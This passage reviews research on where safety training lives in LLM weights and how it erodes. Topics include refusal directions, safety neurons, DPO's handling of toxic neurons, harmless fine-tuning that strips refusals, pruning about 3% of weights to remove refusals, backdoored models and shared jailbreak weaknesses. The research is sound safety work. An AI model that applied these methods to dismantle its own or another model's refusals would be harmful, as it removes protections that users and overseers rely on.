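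After safety training, the activations for safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters. These were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after supervised training. One direction then accounted for 62% of the variation within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe cluster. This fits the finding that a single direction can control refusal in real chat models.

The learned change was also narrow. When a request used operation symbols that the researchers had left out of safety training, models trained with any of the three methods followed the unsafe instruction with over 90% accuracy. ΔW hardly responded to successful attacks, so the model processed them much as it processed safe requests.

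The matrix's shape makes the finding about output directions less striking. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and a random direction would have about three-quarters of its squared length outside that range. The comparison with ordinary instruction training on the same small model is better evidence, because much more of the change from that training stayed within the range.

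Jain and colleagues had no such comparison for real models. They subtracted the Llama 2 7B base weights from the chat weights and again found that the difference's outputs lay largely outside the range of the base matrices. But Llama 2's MLP also expands its input, from 4,096 numbers to 11,008, so a random change would also have over 60% of its squared length outside that range. Meta never released a Llama 2 checkpoint trained only to follow instructions, so, as Jain and colleagues note, their difference mixes instruction training with safety training.

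Their activation results on Llama are more persuasive. Post-training shifted the activations for unsafe prompts further out of the base model's range than those for safe prompts, and this difference grew in later layers. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B also separated the two kinds of prompt into clusters. The prompts were simple verb-and-object pairs, though, so the result may not hold for longer or more ambiguous requests.

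The training method also affects how much safety training reuses the original weights' directions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the main input directions of the safety update with those of the original weights. Their similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 when training could change every weight. The LoRA updates were larger but shifted activations on harmless requests less, so a larger weight change can have a smaller effect on everyday behaviour.

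*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) finds no evidence that safety has its own set of directions in the weights. It compares the update from base to aligned model with the updates from further training on harmful data and on maths problems. If safety had its own directions, harmful fine-tuning should move the weights along the same ones as safety training, since it undoes the same behaviour. But updates from dedicated safety training overlapped most with the maths update. Perhaps any fine-tuning moves the weights mostly along the same few directions. The comparison covers only each update's dominant directions, so it could miss a small component specific to safety, which may be enough to produce refusals.

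### Weights that matter for safety but not for usefulness

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusal depends on in Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for answering ordinary ones.

Many of the weights that mattered most for refusal also mattered for language in general. Removing the top-scoring ones from the 7B model cut its average accuracy on six general benchmarks from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would achieve. The researchers therefore searched for weights that scored high for safety but not for usefulness, which made up about 3% of the total. A similar analysis split each matrix's output into independent directions, called ranks, and isolated about 2.5% of the ranks, or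 fewer than 100 out of 4,096. Removing either set eliminated most refusals but preserved much of the model's general ability.

The loss of general ability varied. Wei and colleagues treated an accuracy above 0.5 as reasonable, but a model at 0.5 has lost about 40% of its original margin over guessing. They detected refusals by phrase matching, so some outputs counted as non-refusals may have been incoherent text. But in one of the rank experiments, the attack success rate reached 71% while accuracy stayed at 0.58, so general damage can't fully explain the loss of refusal.

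The 3% figure describes the part of refusal that researchers can separate from everything else the model does, so it leaves out every weight that refusal shares with ordinary language. The separable part was easier to find in the MLP layers than in the attention layers. The figure does not measure how much safety training changed the model, because Wei and colleagues never used the base checkpoint, and a weight can be essential to refusal even if post-training left it unchanged.

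Wei and colleagues suggest that this sparsity may explain why refusal is so fragile, but their own follow-up complicates that idea. They froze the weights that mattered most for safety, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions. With all but the smallest training set, refusal collapsed just as far with almost half the weights frozen as with none. Fine-tuning can evidently undermine refusal without changing those weights.

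The location of the region also depends on the data. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) repeats the search with ten safety datasets and several methods. It measures overlap as the number of weights the regions share divided by the number that appear in any of them, so identical regions would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the scoring method that Wei and colleagues favoured gave 0.29, and removing weights that also mattered for usefulness lowered this to 0.18. Both scores are far above chance, since two random regions of 1% each would score about 0.005. But the weights that looked most specific to safety varied the most between datasets.

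### Does DPO remove toxicity or route around it?

Researchers have traced one kind of safety training in more detail, using DPO to make a model write less toxic text. The model learns to avoid insults and obscenity when it continues a text, which is a simpler behaviour than refusing a request.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They used the fact that an MLP layer's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

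MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to find a toxicity direction in the residual stream, then picked out the neurons whose value vectors were most similar to it. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults.

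The team then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Every parameter they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic value vectors were still there but were active less often. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the residual stream is (2, 1). Their product is 2, so the neuron is active. If earlier layers add an offset of (−3, 0), the stream becomes (−1, 1), the product is −1, and the neuron contributes almost nothing, even though its weights are the same.

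Lee and colleagues found such an offset, made up of tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contributed to it because inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the direction. To check their account, the researchers made a few toxic neurons easier to activate, and toxicity returned to 0.458.

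This check shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that claim directly in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They ran each original model with its toxic neurons set to their average activations after DPO. If quieting those neurons explained the improvement, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO.

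| Model | Original toxicity | Toxic neurons set to DPO values | Four groups set to DPO values | Full DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Neurons that write towards the toxicity direction became slightly less active, and neurons that write away from it became slightly more active. Yang and colleagues split each kind by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO, giving the four groups in the table.

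The four groups together contain just over half of all MLP neurons, so they are not a compact mechanism. The researchers selected these neurons because their contribution to the toxicity direction fell during DPO. The contribution of the neurons they left out rose, which is probably why the four groups sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO itself.

The two studies agree that DPO leaves the toxic components in place and changes individual weights very little. Lee and colleagues suspect that the small changes come from the part of DPO that keeps a model close to its starting point. If so, small changes may be more typical of DPO than of safety training in general. A cosine of 0.99 also allows more movement than it seems to, since adding a perpendicular change 14% as long as the original vector is enough to produce it. Yang and colleagues give good reason to reject the simpler explanation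 that DPO works mainly by switching off a few toxic neurons.

### Safety neurons

A small set of neurons might still account for most of the effect if researchers selected neurons by how much they changed instead of by what they output. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They trained each base model with SFT and then with DPO on safety preferences, ran the SFT and DPO versions on the same text, and ranked the MLP neurons by how much their activations differed.

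They then had the SFT version write replies, replacing its top neurons' activations with those from the DPO version at every token. Doing this for 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the DPO version's safety score. Replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons had no effect. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of top neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

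The 90% figure depends on how the effect is measured. Copying these neurons closed at least 81% of the gap between the SFT and DPO versions on BeaverTails, but only 71% to 82% on HarmBench. In the base models, it closed about two-thirds of the gap on BeaverTails. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons already exist in base models and that safety training uses them. But the copied activations came from the DPO version, which had computed them using all of its earlier layers. Like adding a refusal direction to a base checkpoint, this shows that the base model responds to the signal but doesn't show that it can produce the signal itself.

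The training method may also have made the change look more localised. Chen and colleagues trained only a multiplier for each MLP activation. This keeps the neurons comparable between versions, but it rules out any change to the attention parameters or to the direction each neuron adds to the residual stream. They acknowledge that developers often train all the weights and that they don't know how this would affect the result. This restriction may partly explain why they needed only about 5% of neurons while Yang and colleagues needed half, although the two teams also measured different behaviours.

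These neurons also affect helpfulness, so "preference neurons" might be a more accurate name than "safety neurons". The neurons that changed most when the team trained for helpfulness were largely the same ones. Copying the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness-trained Llama 2 into a safety-trained one made its replies more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The top safety neurons promoted tokens with no visible connection to harm, including food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets.

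### Reading a model's training from its weights

A change can be spread thinly across the network and still leave a recognisable pattern. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated from weights alone how far someone had trained a model to comply with harmful requests. Their models, which included Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct, were newer than those in most of the work above.

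For each model, they first made reference updates by training it on a single aim: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, or doing ordinary tasks. They averaged the last two into a harmless reference. They then approximated the update of an unknown checkpoint as a mixture:

update ≈ a × (harmful reference) + b × (harmless reference), with a and b ≥ 0

score = a / (a + b)

If the best fit has a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score ranks checkpoints but does not estimate the share of training data that is harmful. Across 760 checkpoints trained on different mixtures, the rank correlation between the score and that share was at least 0.986 in each of the four main models.

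Bao and colleagues tested whether the score reflected training to comply with harmful requests or only exposure to them. They trained matched pairs of checkpoints on identical requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals. Given one checkpoint of each kind, the method scored the one trained on harmful answers higher about 99% of the time. The rank correlation between score and attack success rate ranged from 0.72 in Mistral to 0.93 in Llama.

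Despite this regularity, the direction in the weights that separates harmful from harmless updates is not universal. The cosine between the direction found under LoRA and the one found under full fine-tuning was 0.951 in Olmo but below 0.01 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Even so, references made with one training method ranked checkpoints made with the other almost as well. Different changes to the weights can evidently produce the same behaviour, so finding a safety-related direction in one checkpoint does not reliably show where it will be in another.

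The main experiments also covered only two of the attention matrices in each layer, whereas Jain, Yang and Chen and their colleagues looked for mechanisms in the MLP layers. Each team found a signal where it looked, which is a reason to doubt that safety training changes only the attention matrices or only the MLP layers.

The method can identify only the kinds of training in its references. It did worse than guessing on backdoored models, which behave badly only when a trigger word appears, until Bao and colleagues added backdoored examples to the references. They also tested only SFT, mostly starting from models that had already been through post-training. Applying the method to a released base and chat pair would require running several known kinds of post-training from the same base, including RL if the chat checkpoint had been through it.

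## Fine-tuning chat checkpoints on harmless data

People who download a chat checkpoint often train it further on their own data, such as customer questions or maths problems. Most don't want to weaken its refusals, but *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that even harmless data can do so. Later studies have measured losses ranging from almost nothing to most of a model's refusals, and researchers disagree about the cause.

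### What harmless data did to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with Meta's recommended recipe and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In separate runs, they trained each model for one pass through Alpaca and one pass through Dolly, which both contain everyday instructions with answers. They also attached an image encoder to Llama and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about pictures. They tested each model before and after training on HEx-PHI, a benchmark they compiled for the purpose. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and this section defines the harmfulness rate as the share of replies that scored 5.

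| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after | Llama 2 7B Chat: before | Llama 2 7B Chat: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt.

Every harmfulness rate rose, but most requests still got no fully harmful answer. The Llama 2 7B base checkpoint has a harmfulness rate of 68.6% on the same list of requests, so fine-tuning on harmless data moved the chat checkpoint at most about a quarter of the way to the base checkpoint's rate. In both models, safety fell most consistently on requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, perhaps because the developers' safety data covered those subjects less well.

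Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. In ordinary instruction data, an answer follows almost every request, so training rewards answering and gives the model little practice at refusing. Later researchers proposed and tested more specific explanations.

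### The choice of examples

If a few examples cause most of the loss of safety, a small set of them should do far more damage than a random set of the same size, and a set chosen to avoid them should do very little. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested both predictions on Llama 2 7B Chat. They ranked harmless examples by whether a training step on each would make the model more likely to give harmful answers and less likely to give safe ones. They then fine-tuned the model separately on sets of 100 examples and tested it on 520 harmful requests, none of which the original model had answered harmfully.

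| 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Ranked most risky | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Ranked least risky | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The Alpaca results fit both predictions, but the Dolly results fit only the first. In Dolly, the examples ranked least risky did more damage than random ones, though results varied a lot between runs. Another ranking, based on comparing activations, selected 100 Alpaca examples that raised the rate to 71.0%.

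Many of the risky examples were lists or maths problems. Random maths problems also did more damage than random general instructions. Format could be part of the reason, because harmful instructions often come as numbered steps too. Screening a dataset for harmful content would not catch the risky examples.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, disagree that such examples are the main cause. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples and, separately, on the 100 that each of two ranking methods rated as conflicting least with safety. The random examples raised the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI to 76.2%, and the low-conflict ones raised it to 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on the ranking method. Across this model and two versions with extra safety training, the rates were 63% to 83% with random examples and 53% to 71% with low-conflict ones.

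Guo and colleagues call these losses comparable, but the low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons. Their results show that refusal can collapse without especially risky examples, though the choice of examples may still matter.

The ranking may also be at fault. One of the two methods appears to compare each example only with harmful answers. He et al. had tried that version and found that it failed to identify safe examples. The Alpaca examples it ranked least risky gave a rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for those it ranked most risky. The rate for the least risky examples fell to 3.8% only when the ranking also compared them with safe answers. The improved ranking still needs to be tested on Llama 3.1.

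*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks a model's weights during harmless fine-tuning and finds that they drift steadily towards "danger" directions, while safety directions stay unchanged. Some examples contribute more to the drift than others. This could reconcile the two results, because if ordinary examples each contribute a little, a random set could do serious damage without any outliers, and a selected set could do more damage.

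### The prompt template

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that the loss of safety depends heavily on the text wrapped around each request. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using either the plain chat template or the template with Llama's safety prompt added. They then tested each model with and without the safety prompt on DirectHarm4, a list of 400 harmful requests in four categories where fine-tuned models tend to do badly.

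| Template in training | Template in testing | Harmfulness rate | Maths problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 0% | 6.5% |
| Plain | Plain | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 1.1% | 30.0% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 18.1% | 33.5% |

The worst result came from using the safety prompt in both training and testing. After training with that prompt, the model was safer when tested without it. The prompt had preceded thousands of maths answers in training, so the model may have learned to treat it as a cue to answer. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it when people use the model. In this experiment, that kept the harmfulness rate near 1% but lowered the maths score by about three points.

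However, using different templates for training and testing does not always prevent the loss of refusal. When the researchers trained the model in the plain chat template and tested it without the chat markers, the harmfulness rate was 34.1%, compared with 11.8% for the original model in the same format. The template affects where the loss appears, but something else must explain why it occurs. A single harmfulness rate, measured in one template, can therefore badly misrepresent a fine-tuned model.

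### Training settings

Qi and colleagues had already found that harmfulness generally rose when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca with a higher learning rate or smaller batches than Meta recommends. More passes through the data did not necessarily raise it further, probably because overfitting also made the model worse at giving harmful answers.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the loss of safety often comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and usefulness. In one case where 16% of replies were unsafe, they reduced that share by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. Across Llama models and three instruction datasets, they conclude that developers can largely avoid the problem without adding safety data.

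Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a running average of the weights:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights

With β at 0.99, for example, each update moves the average only 1% of the way towards the current weights, so one erratic batch has little effect and the averaged model stays closer to the original.

Guo and colleagues favour a different explanation, but their results support the argument about settings. They compared LoRA with training every weight. The table gives harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI after training on Alpaca.

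| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| With 256 added refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 added refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
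| With 256 added refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| With about 10,000 added refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

Training with LoRA on 100 examples left Meta's own checkpoint slightly safer. Training all the weights on the same number of examples removed most of its refusals and lowered its score on MMLU, a general exam, from 68.6 to 55.0. Such a large drop after 100 harmless examples suggests that the training was too aggressive. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing, so by then the model had lost much of its general ability as well as its safety training. Qwen is a better example of a model losing its refusals while keeping most of its general ability. After 100 examples, its MMLU score fell by less than five points, while its harmfulness rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

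Training settings can't be the whole explanation, though. He et al. used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes on 100 random Alpaca examples, and Llama 2 7B Chat had a harmfulness rate of 13.0% afterward. Different requests and judges may account for some of the gap between 13.0% and 75.4%, but Llama 2 may also have had more robust safety training.

Gentler methods gave less protection as the number of examples grew. By 5,000 examples, the rate for Llama under LoRA had reached 44.8%. Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that still work well after small changes. After 100 examples, the rate under this method was 63.3% for Llama and 32.7% for Qwen, so it helped much less than LoRA.

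In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it improves at a task. These limits depend partly on how similar the data are. They are compatible with the results on training settings, because even if some loss of safety is unavoidable, most of the loss in a careless run could perhaps be prevented.

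Results are hard to compare because safety scores vary substantially with seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, as *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of the field. A good average can also hide failures, because a model can improve on many requests while it starts to answer a few dangerous ones. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore proposes limiting how often safety gets worse on individual prompts instead of limiting average loss.

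### Developers' safety training and added refusals

Qi and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues all fine-tuned chat checkpoints as the developers released them. Guo and colleagues did too, but their highest figure, 85.7%, comes from a Llama model to which they first added 256 refusals; the figure for Meta's own checkpoint is 75.4%. Every version in their table comes from a developer's Instruct checkpoint, so the table doesn't show what happens to a base checkpoint that researchers aligned themselves.

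Repeating the 100-example test on Dolly gives four combinations of model and dataset in which all weights were trained. In every one, the version with 256 added refusals was safer than the developer's checkpoint before fine-tuning but less safe afterwards. Adding those refusals required a short round of fine-tuning, which may have disturbed the developer's safety training. The versions with about 10,000 added refusals ended up safer than the developer's checkpoint in three of the four combinations, sometimes by only a few points. A harmfulness rate of 0% before fine-tuning did not predict the rate afterwards.

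DPO gave no special protection. A version that Guo and colleagues had trained with DPO on safety preferences went from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 67.9% after 5,000.

How much safety fine-tuning seems to remove also depends on the benchmark. On StrongReject, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct resisted 44.8% of harmful requests. The 10,000 added refusals raised this to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then lowered it to 47.0%, close to the original rate. On HEx-PHI, the same model ended up far less safe than Meta's original checkpoint.

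### Sharpness and curvature

Low-conflict examples can still do serious damage, so some researchers look for an explanation in the geometry of the weights. Fisher sharpness measures how strongly a model's answers respond to a small change in its weights. If the weights move a short distance s in some direction, the probabilities of the answers change, measured in KL divergence, by about

½ × λ × s²

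where λ is the sharpness in that direction. For a move of 0.1, a sharpness of 200 gives a change of 1 nat, while a sharpness of 2 gives only 0.01 nats. Guo and colleagues report the sharpness of each weight matrix in its most sensitive direction. When they measure it on refusals, a high value means that a small weight change in the wrong direction could disturb refusal.

In Llama, the most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the sharpness measured on refusals, compared with 27% on SciQ, a set of science questions. Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions than science knowledge does. Adding safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the final layer's MLP output matrix. Sharpness for science questions rose only 1.2-fold in that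 matrix.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning, but its late layers no longer turn that detection into refusal. They call the link between detection and refusal "routing".

The rise in sharpness could be an effect of lost refusal rather than its cause. The researchers calculated sharpness from the gradients on refusals, and the gradient on a token with probability p is roughly proportional to 1 − p. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.90, 1 − p grows tenfold, and sharpness, which depends on the square of the gradient, grows about a hundredfold. Safety training would therefore lower this measure, and losing refusal would raise it, whatever the mechanism. But this doesn't explain why the rise was confined to the last layers, so the location is probably more informative than the rise itself.

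*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asks why harmless training would affect refusal at all if refusal depends on only a few directions. In a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update would on average have only one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Random changes do seem fairly safe. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* cites work that found a "safety basin" in which random weight changes leave refusal intact, while fine-tuning moves the weights out of the basin.

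According to Springer and colleagues, fine-tuning differs from a random change because its path bends. At the start, the gradient on maths problems may have no component in the sensitive directions. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the maths loss can give it such a component, which then grows with training time t. The distance moved in the sensitive directions therefore grows with the square of time, much as it does for an object under constant acceleration. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance:

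distance in sensitive directions ∝ γt²

loss of safety ∝ λ(γt²)² = λγ²t⁴

Here γ measures how strongly the curvature of the new task pushes the weights towards the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time makes the loss 16 times as large. Refusal could therefore look stable for a while and then fail quickly. A defence that blocks the sensitive directions only in the first updates would not stop the weights from curving towards them later.

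The theorem gives a lower bound for early training that holds only if γ is above zero, and it assumes that the chat checkpoint starts out perfectly aligned. The bound can't hold for a whole training run, because the harmfulness rate can't grow without limit. When Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights, the rate was about as high after 100 examples as after 5,000, so any rapid growth must have ended within the first 100. The rate rose more slowly under LoRA, which would be better for testing the predicted curve.

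*AsFT* bases a fine-tuning method on the shape of the safety basin. It subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one, and finds that weight changes along this difference preserve safety while perpendicular changes quickly reduce it. The method therefore penalises perpendicular changes during fine-tuning. If small random changes are harmless, as earlier work on the basin found, the size of a perpendicular change must matter as well as its direction.

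### What recovery shows

A fine-tuned model may have lost its refusal mechanism, or it may still have it but no longer use it. To find out which, Guo and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into next-token scores, as if that layer were the last. They did this at the first position of the reply, using the Llama model with about 10,000 added refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended up higher.

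Copying the final layer's activation from the model before fine-tuning into the model after fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This result was close to guaranteed, because after the final layer the network only converts the activation into probabilities. The surviving refusal scores are better evidence that some of the mechanism remains.

Refusal also came back after very little training. Ten safety examples reduced the harmfulness rate to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000. Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed little, although one Llama model lost more than ten points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also suggests that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it, based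 on its finding that the geometry of the loss on harmful content stays largely the same after fine-tuning.

Fast recovery suggests that the model has kept something, but doesn't show that it has kept its safety training. A base checkpoint can also separate harmful from harmless requests, and might learn to refuse from a few dozen examples. The evidence lacks a comparison with the number of safety examples a base checkpoint would need to reach the same rate. A model can also reach 0% by refusing everything, and Guo and colleagues report benchmark scores after recovery, not how often the model refuses harmless requests.

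Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data may restore refusals only for requests that resemble those examples. When Lyu and colleagues added safety examples to the maths data, the harmfulness rate fell close to 0% on ordinary lists of harmful requests, which resembled the examples in style. But the rate was still high on 100 requests that combined maths problems with harmful content, almost all of which the original model had resisted. Leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it at test time lowered the rate on these requests too.

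Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data worked less well for Qi and colleagues than later repair did for Guo and colleagues. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the harmfulness rate of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original model's 5.5%. Order may explain part of the difference, since the refusals come last in a repair instead of being mixed with ordinary answers.

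Starting the model's answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful answers, without any training. The harmfulness rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 added refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000. A refusal opening also made the Llama 2 base checkpoint much safer, even though it had no safety training to preserve. This weakens Guo and colleagues' reading of the drop as a sign that the model's knowledge about safety is intact. The large gap between the two Llama models suggests that more safety training leaves a model better at continuing a refusal, even when it no longer starts one on its own.

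### Newer models and incomplete refusals

The Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 results show that the effect extends beyond the models of 2023, but its size remains uncertain. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data caused comparatively modest losses in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Yet one of these Llama models lost most of its refusals when Guo and colleagues trained all its weights. Wang, Hu and colleagues also show that data designed to look harmless can weaken refusal much more than ordinary data does.

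A fine-tuned model may also begin to refuse and then answer anyway. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding model often did this after harmful fine-tuning, even when it had given a refusal a high probability at the start. It is unclear how often fine-tuning on harmless data produces such replies.

The size of the loss also depends on how researchers score the replies. After the model was trained on the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues chose by comparing activations, 94.6% of its replies contained no refusal phrase, but the judge rated only 71.0% as fully harmful.

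## Repeating safety training under controlled conditions

Similar fine-tuning on harmless data reduced refusals by very different amounts in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and Meta changed too much between the two models for anyone to tell why. With open base checkpoints, outside researchers can vary one factor at a time, either by using the same post-training recipe on several base models or by trying different recipes on the same base model.

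Starting from a published base model also saves most of the compute. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* used about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a one-billion-parameter model and about 30 to post-train it. These experiments are still small compared with commercial training. Most of the models below have one to seven billion parameters, and the researchers mostly used public safety data, which may differ considerably from what Meta or Google uses.

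### One recipe on 75 bases

That team started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models covering 25 pretraining corpora. It has three 1B models per corpus, each pretrained separately on 100 billion tokens. The three differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same SFT and DPO twice, with safety examples from the public Tülu 3 data. The two post-training runs used different seeds, which changed only the order of the training examples. This produced 150 models.

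Each model then answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times. Every prompt was a jailbreak, meaning a harmful request worded to get around refusal. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or not, which gave each model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. To compare two models, the researchers computed the correlation between their lists of rates.

The correlation between two models' failure rates measures whether they tend to fail on the same prompts, which their average failure rates don't show. Suppose model A fails to refuse four prompts 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and model B fails 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Their correlation is 1 because B's rate is 10 percentage points higher than A's on every prompt. Model C fails on the same prompts 50%, 70%, 10% and 30% of the time. Its average is 40%, the same as A's, but its correlation with A is −0.6.

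With only 20 replies per prompt, even two identical models would correlate slightly below 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each correlation r by the most that sampling noise would allow:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistent each model's rates are. The researchers estimated them by comparing odd-numbered with even-numbered replies. The table gives the corrected correlations and two more practical measures.

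| What the two models share | Correlation | Relative success of the first model's worst prompts | Same best attack template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same base | 0.984 | 99% | 67% |
| The same corpus, different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 93% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% | – |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 corpora. Based on the squared correlations, one model's rates account for about 97% of the variation in another's when both come from the same base, but only about 66% when they come from different pretraining runs on the same data.

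The difference looks smaller in the middle column. The researchers tested the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model on another. A model from a different run on the same corpus broke on them only about 7% less often. All the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and fail against the strongest jailbreaks, which raises every correlation in the table. When the researchers subtracted the average effect of each request and each attack template on a subset of 1,212 prompts, the gap between sharing a base and sharing only a corpus grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

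Pretraining again from the same random seed produces a different base because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a step-by-step check of such repeats, the weights differed by a few parts per million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. The researchers pretrained one of the 75 bases twice more from its original seed. After safety training, models from these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that corpus than to the 0.985 for a shared base. Two models from one base therefore have similar weaknesses because they started post-training from the same trained network, not just because they share a seed.

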